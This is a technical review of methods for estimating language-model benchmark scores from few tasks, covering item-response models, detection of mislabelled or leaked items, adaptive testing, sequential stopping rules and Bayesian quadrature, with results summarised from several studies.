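A right-or-wrong mark discards information. On a multiple-choice question, a language model assigns a probability to each option, and a model that gives the correct option 95% is different from one that gives it 40% and narrowly picks it. Takayama and Shimizu propose fitting both kinds of data together in one two-parameter model. Let q be the probability that a model gave to the correct option, and P the success rate that the item-response formula predicts. Each answer then contributes

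q log P + (1 − q) log(1 − P)

to a total, and the fitting procedure looks for the abilities and task properties that make the total as large as possible. For models that reveal only their final answers, q is simply 1 or 0. Both kinds of model therefore end up on the same ability scale.

In Takayama and Shimizu's simulations, adding 50 models with probabilities to 100 models with right-or-wrong marks improved the estimates of task properties slightly more than adding 100 models with marks. Using probabilities could therefore reduce the number of models needed for calibration, though the size of the gain depends on how little random noise they gave the simulated probabilities. Adding models with marks, which are noisier, to 100 models with probabilities at first made the estimates worse, because the method gives every observation equal weight.

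The method assumes that a model's average probability of answering correctly on a task equals its success rate, but this assumption failed on real data. Takayama and Shimizu combined MMLU results for 6,544 model entries from two leaderboards. One recorded the probability each model gave to the correct option, and the other recorded whether its answer was right or wrong. For the 22 models on both leaderboards, the right-or-wrong data tended to produce higher ability estimates. For example, a model that always gives the correct option a 60% probability scores 0.6 on the first leaderboard and 1 on the second. Most of the overall gap disappeared when Takayama and Shimizu converted the probabilities into final answers.

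An evaluator who wants to estimate accuracy must therefore avoid estimating average confidence instead. Many current models also don't provide usable probabilities. Some developers withhold them, and a model that reasons at length before answering has no simple probability for each option at the start.

### Wrong answer keys

Item-response models assume that stronger AI models do better on every task. If a task's answer key is wrong, stronger models are more likely to give the true answer and be marked wrong, so success falls as ability rises. A two-parameter model can represent this with a negative discrimination. If the fitting program allows only positive values, the task will look extremely difficult or unrelated to ability. A one-parameter model can only adjust the task's difficulty.

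On a small test, one wrong answer key can also distort the predictions for all the other tasks. Suppose the model in the five-task example had answered task 4 correctly but lost the mark because the key was wrong. With the correct mark, its estimated ability would have been 2.27 instead of 1.12, and its estimated pool score would have been 84% instead of 69%.

The same distortions help to find bad tasks. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, analysed the answers of 114 models to about 21,000 tasks from seven benchmarks. They used a four-parameter model, which adds a ceiling d, the success rate of an arbitrarily strong model:

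P = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

For each task, they fitted this curve twice, with the ceiling fixed first at 1 and then at 0. If the second curve fits the answers better, success falls as ability rises, and the answer key may be wrong. Of the 200 most suspicious tasks, 95% had wrong keys. Of all 874 flagged tasks, 81% had a wrong key or no clear best answer, compared with 3% of the unflagged tasks.

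These percentages rely on the judgements of another language model, GPT-5.4, because checking every task by hand was impractical. If strong models share a misconception, they may reject a correct key and GPT-5.4 may agree with them. A task with a correct key can also look mislabelled if weak models guess at random and strong models all choose the same tempting wrong option. Land and Bikel therefore treat flagged tasks as candidates for review and don't correct them automatically. A much simpler check also did well. It ranked tasks by how often the ten strongest models disagreed with the key, and 91.5% of its top 200 tasks were mislabelled.

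*Fantastic Bugs* uses a related test that doesn't require fitting a curve. If one ability underlies all the answers, models that solve one task should be more likely to solve any other, so every pair of tasks should be positively correlated. Truong and colleagues flagged the 50 tasks with the lowest average correlations in each of nine benchmarks and asked experts to review them. In the benchmark where this worked best, 84% of the flagged tasks were faulty. In GSM8K, many of the faults were in the grading program, which on one question accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". However, a sound task can also have negative correlations if it tests a different skill from the rest.

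### Guessing and leaked answers

Lucky guesses keep weak AI models' success rates above zero. If the item-response model has no guessing parameter, the fitted curve becomes flatter and the task looks easier than it is. Adding the parameter solves this in principle, but estimating it requires results from enough weak models to fit the bottom of the curve.

Leaked answers can have a similar effect. If a question and its answer were in most past models' training data, even weak models solve it, and the fitted guessing value is high. If they were in only some models' training data, success depends partly on that exposure, which lowers the discrimination. If the test tasks were in a new model's training data, its ability estimate is too high, and the method carries the error over to all the tasks the model didn't take.

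*Lost in Benchmarks?* interprets unusually high guessing values as a sign of leaks and low ceilings as a sign of badly written questions. Zhou and colleagues fitted the four-parameter model to 41,871 tasks from 11 benchmarks. They found high guessing values in ARC-C, HellaSwag and MMLU, and low ceilings in the science benchmarks TheoremQA and GPQA Diamond. The evidence for either interpretation is weak. They had results from only 12 language models, so each task's four properties were estimated from at most 12 marks. The three benchmarks with high guessing values are all multiple-choice, where successful guesses are normal. A low ceiling may simply mean that a question was too hard for all 12 models.

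Searching directly for leaked questions gives more convincing evidence. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) used web searches and a language model to check whether benchmark questions appeared online with their answers. It flagged 47% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Across the 12 benchmarks it examined, models tended to score higher on questions that were online and lower on badly written ones.

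Wrong keys offer another way to detect leaks, because a model that agrees with them may have learned the key. Land and Bikel found one such case among reward models, which judge the quality of answers. On comparison tasks with suspect keys, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with the key 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. It may have seen the benchmark's data in training, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmark, but the answers alone can't show which.

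These checks need a large and varied set of past models. When Land and Bikel used all 114 models, 98% of the 100 tasks their method ranked as most suspicious had wrong answer keys. That share fell to 90% with 29 models and 71% with seven. *Fantastic Bugs* (Truong and colleagues) recommends using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations.

Evaluators who find a bad task must decide whether to count it. The published full-pool score includes the task's faulty marks, so an estimate of that score must include them too. Leaving the task out gives an estimate of the score on a corrected benchmark, which can be very different. When reviewers corrected GSM8K, the model DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest to second place.

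## Does it help to choose each question from the answers so far?

An AI model that has just solved ten hard tasks will almost certainly solve an easy one, so the evaluator learns little from the easy task. Adaptive testing avoids such tasks by using the answers so far to choose the next one, as some nursing and medical licensing exams do. The method needs a measure of how much the evaluator would learn from each task, and item-response models provide one.

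### The information in a task

In the two-parameter model, the information a task gives about ability is

I = a²P(1 − P)

where a is the task's discrimination and P is the model's chance of solving it. The formula compares signal with noise. The signal is aP(1 − P), the rate at which the chance of success rises with ability. The noise is P(1 − P), the variance of a single right-or-wrong answer. Squaring the signal and dividing by the noise gives the formula.

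Information is highest when P is 50%, which happens when the task's difficulty equals the model's ability. For a discrimination of 1.5, this maximum is 2.25 × 0.25, or 0.56. If the task is two units too easy, the model solves it 95% of the time and the information falls to 0.10. The information is also 0.10 if the task is two units too hard.

The information from separate tasks adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly

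standard error = 1 / √(total information)

A standard error of 0.316 requires total information of 10. If each task has a discrimination of 1.5, that takes about 18 tasks whose difficulty matches the model's ability, or nearly 100 tasks that are two units too easy.

High discrimination helps only when a task's difficulty is close to the model's ability. A task with a discrimination of 3 gives 2.25 units of information when the two are equal, as much as four of the tasks above, but only 0.02 when they are two units apart on the ability scale. The evaluator therefore needs a rough idea of the model's ability before such tasks are worth running.

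### The adaptive loop

The evaluator first fits the tasks' properties to past models' answers. The test then goes as follows:

1. Start from a provisional ability, usually the average of the past models, with a prior around it.
2. Run a first task. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) uses the one whose difficulty is nearest the middle of the scale, while other versions pick one at random.
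3. Re-estimate the ability from all the answers so far.
4. Calculate the information of every unused task at the new estimate, and run the task with the most.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the standard error is small enough or the budget runs out.

Suppose the prior for a model's ability is a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the pool has tasks of every difficulty, all with a discrimination of 1.5. If the model solves a first task of difficulty 0, its most probable ability rises to 0.49, so the next task has a difficulty of about 0.5. The model's most probable ability then rises to 0.87 if it solves that task and falls to 0.13 if it fails.

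At the end, the evaluator can report the ability or convert it into an estimated full-pool score, as with a fixed test.

The loop can also account for the cost of running each question. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, found that questions from one set cost 60 times as much to run as questions from another. They divided each question's information by the number of tokens (pieces of text) it was likely to use. Predicting real models' scores on 112 other sets of tasks, with an average error of 7 points, then took 22,000 tokens instead of 141,000.

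### How much the choice of tasks adds

An adaptive test differs from a random sample in how it chooses tasks and in using an item-response model to score them. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) measured the two effects separately in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*. They fitted two-parameter models to the results of 102 language models on six benchmarks. They then tested six other models at 61 to 94 stages of each model's training, using real results rather than simulated ones.

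Their yardsticks were rank and smoothness, not the full-pool score. For rank, they used results on one benchmark to predict a model's place on another that tests similar skills. For smoothness, they measured how much a model's results jumped from one stage of training to the next. Lower numbers are better in both columns, which show results with 100 tasks per benchmark:

| Method | Error in predicted rank | Variation between stages |
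|---|---|---|
| Random tasks, average score | 16.9 | 19.8 |
| Random tasks, ability estimate | 10.6 | 17.8 |
| Adaptive tasks, ability estimate | 8.7 | 6.1 |

The scoring produced most of the improvement in rank, while the choice of tasks accounted for most of the improvement in smoothness. With 500 tasks, choosing them adaptively reduced the rank error by only 0.1. Smoothness is a weaker measure than accuracy, because a method that made the same mistake at every stage would also produce a smooth curve.

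*Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared how many questions adaptive and random choice needed to estimate a test-taker's ability with a standard error of 0.316. The 2,815 available questions came from a Chinese national exam for medical students, and their properties were fitted to the answers of more than 40,000 people. Across 3,600 simulated test-takers, adaptive choice needed 58 questions on average and random choice needed 89, with item-response scoring in both cases.

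A saving of about a third is probably close to a best case, because the simulated answers came from the same item-response model that scored them. Even so, 58 questions is far more than the 18 in the ideal example. One reason is that the exam's questions had an average discrimination of only 1.01. At that level, a perfectly matched question gives 0.26 units of information, so reaching a total of 10 takes about 39 questions. The simulated abilities also ranged from −3.5 to 3.5, while the difficulties ranged only from −1.1 to 1.4, so many test-takers had no well-matched questions.

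Zheng and colleagues then tested 38 real AI models and needed an average of 37 questions for each. Some middling models needed only 23, but the strongest, o1, needed 73 because even the hardest questions were too easy for it. The ability estimates correlated at 0.988 with those from all 2,815 questions. Both sets of estimates reportedly ranked the models in the same order, which is hard to explain because many neighbouring models differed in ability by only 0.01 or 0.02. With a standard error of about 0.3, some of them should have swapped places.

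In *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026) adapted the one-parameter model to tasks with graded scores, such as summaries and translations. They treat a score as normally distributed around its expected value μ, with a variance proportional to μ(1 − μ). A task then still gives the most information when the expected score is halfway up the scale. They replayed the stored scores of 21 real models, ranking four at a time and treating the other 17 as past models. They compared the results with the ranking from the full evaluation.

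With about 20 tasks per model, 2% of the full budget, the adaptive ranking had a Kendall's tau correlation of 0.75 with the full ranking, compared with 0.62 for random sampling. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs of models in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so, ignoring ties, the adaptive method ordered about 88% of pairs correctly and random sampling about 81%.

A fixed set of the most discriminating tasks reached 0.71, so most of the gain didn't require adaptive testing. But the fixed set scored only 0.63, against 0.76 for adaptive testing, on models from companies whose models weren't used in the fitting. On one benchmark, it put these models in nearly reverse order. The 2% also excludes the resources used to fit the task properties. Balkır and colleagues estimate that an evaluator recovers these only after testing about 70 models on the same dataset.

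Evaluators who want the full-pool score have less evidence to go on. She and Lin (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking in Production*, replayed 574 real runs of a data-analysis agent on a benchmark of 519 questions, using the earlier half as past results. These were the average errors on the later half, in percentage points:

| Method | 100 questions | 200 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 2.94 | 1.79 |
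| Adaptive, one ability | 2.92 | 1.37 |
| Adaptive, several abilities | 1.97 | 1.03 |

With 100 questions, adaptive testing with a single ability was no better than random sampling. A fixed set of questions spread evenly over the range of difficulty did slightly better, at 2.65. The questions that are most informative about one ability don't necessarily represent everything the benchmark tests, but the version with several abilities could choose questions for the abilities it had covered least. With 200 questions, adaptive testing probably did better because it had already used most of the questions with uncertain results, and the rest were easier to predict.

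### When to stop

An evaluator can fix the number of tasks in advance or continue until the estimate is precise enough. The second approach saves tasks because some models need far fewer than others. Hofmann and colleagues, for example, stopped when the standard error fell below the typical ability gap between neighbouring models on a leaderboard. They needed about 20 tasks at the start of a model's training and more than 80 midway through.

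Ordinary 95% intervals are unsafe if the evaluator wants to stop as soon as one model looks better than another. Their 5% chance of error assumes a single check, after a number of tasks chosen beforehand. Each extra check adds a chance of error, and an evaluator who stops when a difference looks clear is likely to stop when the results are misleading. In *Rank Confidence Sequences*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) simulated six equally good models and checked their ranking 200 times as results arrived. Ordinary methods with a nominal error rate of 5% produced at least one false statement in 30% to 51% of runs.

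Their replacement allows a check after every task. An imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and, before each task, bets a quarter of their current money that model A will outscore model B. The money grows by a quarter if only A solves the task, shrinks by a quarter if only B does, and otherwise stays the same. If A is no better than B and the tasks are random draws from a wide domain, the gambler can't expect to gain money, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20. The evaluator can therefore declare A better as soon as the money reaches 20 units, which takes at least 14 tasks. Fixed pools need a small adjustment for the tasks already used, and rankings of several models need a stricter version that covers every pair.

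*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents a Bayesian stopping rule developed at the UK AI Security Institute. It doesn't choose tasks or require fitted task properties, but the evaluator must put the tasks in random order. As the model works through them, with repeats, the program regularly updates a probability distribution for the model's average success rate. By default, it stops when the 97% interval is narrow enough, for example less than 5 percentage points wide, or has almost stopped shrinking. It also stops repeating any task whose success rate is already clear.

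Pilditch tried this on real models in nine settings, each with about 200 tasks and ten attempts per task. The rule would have saved between 57% and 97% of the attempts, with scores that differed from the full-run scores by 0.6 points on average. But comparing the rule with ten attempts per task makes the savings look larger, since repeated runs usually add less precision than new tasks. For right-or-wrong tasks, the rule would still have used roughly 320 to 820 attempts, more than the 200 or so needed to run every task once.

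The argument for checking a Bayesian interval repeatedly is that it depends only on the prior and the observed answers, not on why the evaluator stopped. Such intervals can still contain the true value less often than their stated level suggests. In one of Pilditch's simulations, 94% intervals contained it only about 80% of the time.

Intervals can also become narrow too soon when a model has failed everything so far, even though it might occasionally succeed. If the estimated success rate is below 1%, Pilditch's program multiplies the interval's width by five before applying its stopping rule.

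Both of these stopping methods rely on a random order of tasks, so an evaluator can't add them to the adaptive loop unchanged. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, combine adaptive choice with intervals that are valid whenever the evaluator stops. They draw each task at random, with higher, known probabilities for tasks that look more useful, then correct the estimate for the unequal probabilities. Still, drawing tasks with equal probability sometimes worked better. Adaptive choice can do worse if the predictions behind it are poor or if it makes some tasks very unlikely to be drawn.

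### Drawbacks and replies

An adaptive test gives each model tasks that it has about an even chance of solving, so the plain average no longer estimates the model's accuracy on the full set. In the medical study, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen-Max both answered 72.8% of the full set correctly, but scored 56% and 65% on their adaptive tests. The evaluator has to report an ability estimate or a predicted score on the full set instead, and both depend on the item-response model. With a random sample, the evaluator can still use the plain average if the item-response model turns out to be wrong.

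Comparisons between two models are also less precise when the models get different tasks. The loss of precision is smaller for models of similar ability, because the selection loop tends to give them similar tasks. Ling and colleagues recommend keeping a complete log of each model's test so that others can reproduce it.

Balkır and colleagues warn that if the choice of tasks is predictable, developers could tune their models to the tasks that come up most often. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* reduces this risk by picking at random from the five most informative tasks at each step.

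Running tasks in sequence takes longer than running them all at once. If each task takes an hour, 58 adaptive tasks take 58 hours, while 89 randomly chosen tasks could finish in one hour on enough machines. Choosing tasks in batches shortens the wait but makes less use of each answer. The delay hardly matters for short questions, and the medical tests took about eight minutes on average. She and Lin found adaptive testing the most accurate method for their agent, but their team adopted a fixed set of questions because it was simpler to operate.

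Errors in the fitted task properties are harder to deal with, because the loop tends to pick tasks with high fitted discrimination, and some of those values are too high by chance. Suppose 18 well-matched tasks have a fitted discrimination of 1.5 but a true value of 1. The test will stop when the standard error appears to be 0.316 but is really 0.47. Balkır and colleagues avoid this by giving all tasks the same discrimination and removing tasks on which weaker models do better than stronger ones.

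Errors in estimated difficulty can also lead an adaptive test to choose the wrong task. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) estimated task difficulties from the results of nine AI models. Leaving out one model hardly changed the order of the tasks by difficulty, but it changed the estimates by more than the fitted statistical model would predict from chance. An adaptive test uses those estimates to choose tasks, so it could choose different ones even if the order stayed the same.

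Favouring tasks with high discrimination helps to avoid those with wrong answer keys, which usually discriminate poorly. Hofmann and colleagues found that an adaptive test of 100 MMLU questions contained 0.01 mislabelled questions on average, compared with 0.75 in a random one.

Choosing each question from the answers so far works less well for a new model that is stronger than all the past ones. Tasks that no past model solved all get the same maximum difficulty, although some may be much harder than others. A stronger model soon reaches these tasks, and the evaluator then can't use the fitted properties to choose between them. Hofmann and colleagues therefore also recommend refitting the properties regularly.

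## How does Bayesian quadrature estimate an average from a few chosen tasks?

Bayesian quadrature links tasks to each other directly, whereas item-response models link them only through ability. If past models that solved one task usually solved another, or if two tasks have similar wording, a result on the first changes the prediction for the second. The evaluator then averages the observed scores together with the predictions for the untested tasks.

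"Quadrature" is an old word for calculating an integral, which amounts to an average over a continuous range. Mathematicians developed Bayesian quadrature for that purpose. In their survey *Bayesian Quadrature*, Mahsereci and Karvonen (2026) credit Persi Diaconis and Anthony O'Hagan with popularising the method in the late 1980s. A benchmark is a simpler case because its average is a sum over a list of tasks.

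### Gaussian processes and kernels

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Here the function gives the new model's score on each task. For a fixed pool, the Gaussian process is a joint bell curve over the whole list of scores, and two ingredients define it:

- The prior mean μ(x) is the score the evaluator expects on task x before running anything.
- The kernel k(x, x′) is the covariance between the scores on tasks x and x′. For a single task, k(x, x) is the variance, which measures how unsure the evaluator is about that score.

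An evaluator with a response table can calculate both from past results. The prior mean is the past models' average score on the task, and the kernel is

k(x, x′) = Σ (yᵢ(x) − μ(x)) (yᵢ(x′) − μ(x′)) / (N − 1)

where yᵢ(x) is past model i's score on task x and the sum runs over all N past models.

Without past results on these tasks, the evaluator can use their text. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel:

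k(x, x′) = s² exp(−d² / 2ℓ²)

Here s² is the variance of each score, d is the distance between the two tasks' embeddings and ℓ is a length scale. Scores on tasks one length scale apart have a correlation of 0.61, which falls to 0.14 at two length scales. Matérn kernels also decline with distance but allow scores to change more abruptly between nearby tasks.

### From observed scores to an estimated average

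Suppose the evaluator runs a set of tasks X and observes the scores y. The updated mean and covariance for every task in the pool are

m(x) = μ(x) + k(x, X) K⁻¹ (y − μ(X))

c(x, x′) = k(x, x′) − k(x, X) K⁻¹ k(X, x′)

K is the matrix of covariances between the tested tasks, with a noise variance σ² added to each diagonal entry. In the first formula, y − μ(X) is how far the new model's scores differ from what the evaluator expected. Multiplying by K⁻¹ avoids counting the same surprise twice when tested tasks are correlated, and k(x, X) carries the surprise over to task x. For a pool of M tasks, the average score then has

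mean = Σ m(x) / M

variance = Σ Σ c(x, x′) / M²

where the double sum covers every pair of tasks.

The small response table in the first section illustrates this. Past models A, B and C averaged 100%, 67%, 100%, 33%, 33% and 0% on the six tasks, so the estimate for model D before any test is 56%. D solved task 1, but so did every past model, so that result doesn't change the estimate. D then failed task 4, scoring 33 points below the prediction. The past models had the same results on tasks 4 and 5, so the prediction for task 5 also falls by 33 points, to 0%. Task 2's covariance with task 4 is half of task 4's variance, so its prediction falls by half as much, from 67% to 50%. Without noise, the estimated score is 2.5 out of 6, or 42%, the same as the estimate from matching D with the similar models B and C.

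No past model solved task 6, so its variance and covariances are all zero, and the formula gives a prediction of 0% with no uncertainty, however well D does on other tasks. More generally, a kernel built from N past models allows only N − 1 independent patterns of deviation from the average. After N − 1 well-chosen results, the calculated variance is therefore zero apart from the noise term, even if the estimate is still wrong.

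### Choosing tasks to reduce the variance

The evaluator can calculate in advance how much each untested task would reduce the variance of the average:

reduction = C(x)² / (c(x, x) + σ²)

C(x), the covariance between the score on task x and the pool average, equals the mean of c(x, x′) over all tasks x′. The evaluator runs the task that would most reduce uncertainty about the pool average, updates the covariances and repeats.

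Suppose a pool has four tasks, with tasks 1 and 2 forming one pair and tasks 3 and 4 forming another. Scores within a pair have a correlation of 0.8, and scores from different pairs are uncorrelated. Every task has prior variance v, and there is no noise. The variance of the average is the sum of all 16 entries in the covariance matrix divided by 16. Before any tasks are run, this is (4v + 4 × 0.8v) / 16 = 0.45v.

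All four tasks are equally useful at this point, so suppose the evaluator runs task 1. That task's score is then known exactly, and task 2 keeps 1 − 0.8² = 0.36 of its variance. The other pair still contributes 3.6v, so the variance of the average is (0.36v + 3.6v) / 16 = 0.2475v. Running task 2 next would remove only the 0.36v, whereas running task 3 would leave 0.36v in each pair and reduce the variance of the average to 0.72v / 16 = 0.045v.

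| Tasks tested | Variance of the average | Standard deviation if v = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.45v | 34 points |
| 1 | 0.2475v | 25 points |
| 1 and 2 | 0.225v | 24 points |
| 1 and 3 | 0.045v | 11 points |

In this example, if all four tasks have the same prior mean, the plain average of two random tasks has a mean squared error of 0.183v. Applying quadrature to two random tasks lowers the error to 0.105v, and applying it to one task from each pair lowers it to 0.045v. A plain average of one task from each pair does almost as well, at 0.05v, which is the idea behind low-discrepancy designs.

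The formula for the reduction in variance doesn't use the new model's scores, so the evaluator can choose all the tasks beforehand and run them at once, unlike in an adaptive test. The drawback is that surprising scores don't change the choice of tasks or increase the calculated variance.

### ProEval

*Active Surrogate Estimators* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2022) estimates performance from the output of a predictive model trained during the test. *ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, Google DeepMind, April 2026) starts instead from past models' results, and uses the Gaussian process both to estimate scores and to search for failures.

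The estimation experiments used results from 16 models on nine datasets. Each model was treated in turn as the new one, with the others available as past models. GSM8K and SVAMP contain similar mathematics problems, StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions that require several facts, and GQA has questions about images. The experiments used only the professional law questions from MMLU. The models judged whether conversations, images or comments were unsafe or toxic on the other four datasets, DICES, DIVE, Jigsaw and ToxicChat, and a mismatch with human labels counted as a failure.

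The test budget was 1% of each pool, or between 7 and 20 tasks. These are the estimation errors for Gemini 2.5 Flash in percentage points, with a kernel built from past scores:

| Dataset | Pool | Tasks run | Random sampling | Quadrature, random tasks | Quadrature, chosen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES | 1,500 | 15 | 10.0 | 6.4 | 6.7 |
| DIVE | 1,500 | 15 | 10.8 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| GQA | 2,000 | 20 | 5.2 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
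| GSM8K | 1,319 | 13 | 4.0 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Jigsaw | 1,500 | 15 | 5.3 | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| MMLU law | 1,534 | 15 | 6.3 | 4.8 | 0.6 |
| StrategyQA | 1,603 | 16 | 6.2 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| SVAMP | 700 | 7 | 6.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| ToxicChat | 1,500 | 15 | 6.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Average | | | 6.7 | 2.7 | 1.5 |

The figures for random tasks are averages over five runs. The selection rule always picks the same tasks, so each figure in the last column comes from a single run, and some of the very small errors may be due to luck.

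Gemini 2.5 Flash was also a favourable case. Across all 140 combinations of model and dataset that Huang and colleagues report, the average error was 7.5 points for random sampling, 5.0 for quadrature on random tasks and 3.8 for quadrature on chosen tasks. Quadrature on chosen tasks beat random sampling in 116 of the 140. Halving the error of random sampling would take about four times as many tasks.

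That is well short of the paper's headline claim of 8 to 65 times fewer tasks. The claim is based on results for Gemini 2.5 Flash on four datasets, and compares how many tasks each method needed to reduce its error to 1 point. An evaluator can't tell when the error has reached 1 point without knowing the true score. A method can also do well on this measure if its estimate passes close to the true score by chance.

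### Past averages, the kernel or the choice of tasks?

Quadrature could improve on random sampling by using past models' average scores, by using the kernel to predict untested tasks, or by choosing better tasks. Across the 140 combinations, the first two together reduced the average error by 2.5 points, and choosing the tasks reduced it by another 1.2 points.

Separating the effect of the past averages from that of the kernel requires knowing the prior mean's error before any tasks are run, which Huang and colleagues don't report. They find that the method often gets within 1 point after only one or two tasks, and they attribute this partly to the strong prior. One or two right-or-wrong answers contain so little information that the prior was probably close already.

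The reported results allow a rough check on two datasets. On ToxicChat, some of the weaker methods appear to have predicted no failures, so their errors equal the models' failure rates, which ranged only from 3.8% to 6.3%. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed 5.4% of the tasks, and the other 15 models failed 5.2% on average. An evaluator who reported that average without running any tasks would have been off by 0.2 percentage points, the same error as quadrature with 15 chosen tasks. The large improvement over random sampling on ToxicChat therefore did not require the kernel or the choice of tasks.

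The evidence from SVAMP is more mixed. If the evaluator leaves out the three weakest of the 15 other models, the rest have an average failure rate of 3.9%, inferred in a similar way. Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate is 4.1%, so using that average as the estimate would again have given an error of only 0.2 points, smaller than the 0.5 in the table. Including all 15 models raises the average to 6.7% and the error to 2.6 points. In a separate test that used every past model, quadrature with seven tasks had an error of only 0.4 points, so the kernel seems to have corrected a poor prior mean in that case.

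### Text kernels and new benchmarks

On a new benchmark, the kernel has to come from the tasks' text. Huang and colleagues tried two methods. The first uses embeddings from an existing language model and a prior mean of 50% for every task. The second adds a small neural network that adjusts the embeddings to fit past results on other benchmarks.

For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the unadjusted embeddings gave a smaller error than random sampling on six of the nine datasets. They did worse on DICES (26.0 points against 10.0), StrategyQA (13.4 against 6.2) and SVAMP (8.3 against 6.5), which made their average error over all nine datasets slightly higher, at 7.1 points compared with 6.7. The adjusted embeddings beat random sampling on only four datasets and had an average error of 7.3 points. Part of the problem on SVAMP may be the prior mean of 50%, because the model solves 96% of the pool and seven tasks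 can't easily move the estimate that far.

Choosing tasks can increase the error when the kernel is poor. In the main experiments with all 16 models, the average error with adjusted embeddings was 5.8 points on random tasks and 6.9 on chosen ones. With a kernel built from past scores, choosing the tasks reduced the error. An evaluator who chooses tasks this way relies on the kernel both to select them and to generalise from them.

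Better embeddings help to some extent. In a small test on StrategyQA with 50 tasks, the error ranged from 4.3 points with the best of four embedding models to 9.0 with the weakest. Huang and colleagues also tried combining each question's embedding with an embedding of the new model's written reasoning. This lowered the error on six of seven datasets, but the evaluator has to run the new model on every task to get the reasoning, so the method can only save money on grading.

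### Right-or-wrong scores and the normal distribution

The formulas assume that scores follow bell curves, but most of these scores are either 0 or 1, so predictions can fall outside the possible range. Suppose every task has a prior mean of 50% and the same variance, and one untested task has a correlation of 0.7 with each of two uncorrelated tasks. If the new model solves both, its predicted score on the untested task is 120%.

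Huang and colleagues accept this because the normal distribution makes the calculations exact and fast. A Gaussian process designed for right-or-wrong data requires approximations, and the version they tried did badly, with errors of 16.5 points on StrategyQA and 5.2 on SVAMP. They also tried rounding each prediction to 0 or 1 before averaging. Rounding can distort the average because it turns a thousand tasks with a predicted 60% chance of success into a thousand predicted successes. It sometimes helped, but for Gemini 2.5 Flash on MMLU law it raised the error from 0.6 to 8.3 points.

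### What the theory guarantees

Huang and colleagues prove that their estimator is unbiased and bound its error. The proof assumes that the past models and the new model are random draws from the same Gaussian process, so it doesn't show that the estimate is unbiased for a particular new model that behaves differently. The error bound limits how far the estimate is from the one the evaluator would make if they knew the true prior mean and kernel, rather than from the model's true score.

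The guarantee also requires many more past models than the experiments had. The denominator of the bound contains N − t − 2, where N is the number of past models and t is the number of tasks run. With at most 15 past models, this term is zero for GSM8K, where 13 tasks were run, and negative for every other dataset except SVAMP. Even on SVAMP, the bound at 95% confidence allows errors hundreds of times larger than the full 0–100% scale.

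Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be loose but argue that the estimates are accurate anyway. The bound becomes informative only when past models greatly outnumber the tasks in the pool. The researchers suggest that developers may have that many models, because they often test many saved versions of a model while trying different training settings.

Mahsereci and Karvonen stress that the calculated variance comes from the prior, whereas the sample variance of a random sample comes from the observed scores. They also consider some mismatch between the prior and the real function inevitable outside toy problems. The calculated variance doesn't protect against this mismatch. If the kernel overstates the correlations between tasks, for example, the evaluator's interval will be too narrow.

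In their survey, Mahsereci and Karvonen use two simple functions to show how much a method's assumptions matter. A classical rule that assumes the function resembles a polynomial integrates the smooth curve eˣ almost perfectly with very few points, but loses this advantage on a function with a sharp corner. Random sampling converges slowly on both because it assumes almost nothing. Bayesian quadrature can use whatever assumptions the evaluator puts into the kernel, but Mahsereci and Karvonen conclude that it can never be as general as random sampling.

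They name the amount of computation and averaging the kernel over the whole domain as the main practical difficulties. Neither matters much for a small test on a fixed benchmark, because K has only 20 rows when the evaluator runs 20 tasks, and averaging the kernel means adding up a finite list. Choosing a prior that fits the new model is much harder.

### Quadrature on discrete spaces

Most theory on Bayesian quadrature deals with smooth functions of continuous variables, but a benchmark is a list of separate tasks. *BayesSum* (Kang, Briol and colleagues, 2025) applies the same formulas to discrete spaces such as whole numbers and sequences of symbols. Under one of its kernels, the correlation between two sequences falls as they differ in more positions.

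Bayesian quadrature was tested against random sampling on estimating the average of a known function over all 14 million sequences of 15 symbols, where each symbol has three possible values. Doubling the number of samples cut the error by about 31% with random sampling and about 55% with Bayesian quadrature. When the samples for Bayesian quadrature were chosen to be as informative as possible, doubling their number cut the error by about 58%.

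The advantage shrank as the sequences became longer, so it may also shrink for text embeddings with thousands of dimensions. Huang and colleagues compressed their embeddings to 16 numbers in some tests, which eases the problem but may discard information about what makes a task hard. Kang and colleagues also used functions whose structure suited the kernel, and they didn't test AI benchmarks.

The theoretical guarantee is weak for small tests because the error bound is proportional to the share of total probability that the samples don't cover. In a benchmark whose tasks all have equal weight, testing 1% of them leaves 99% uncovered, so the bound is only 1% lower than with no tests. The guarantee also requires distinct samples because, without noise, repeating a sample adds no information and makes the covariance matrix K impossible to invert.

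The calculated uncertainty was about right in the test on sequences. It was too large in the tests on a Poisson distribution and on a model used for protein sequences, because the kernels in those two tests had no upper limit.

### Ill-matched past models

A kernel built from past scores, like fitted task difficulties, works only if the new model tends to fail the same tasks as the past models. In one experiment on GSM8K, Huang and colleagues built a separate prior from each pair of past models. The worst pairs gave errors up to 100 times larger than the best, and the best pair depended on the new model.

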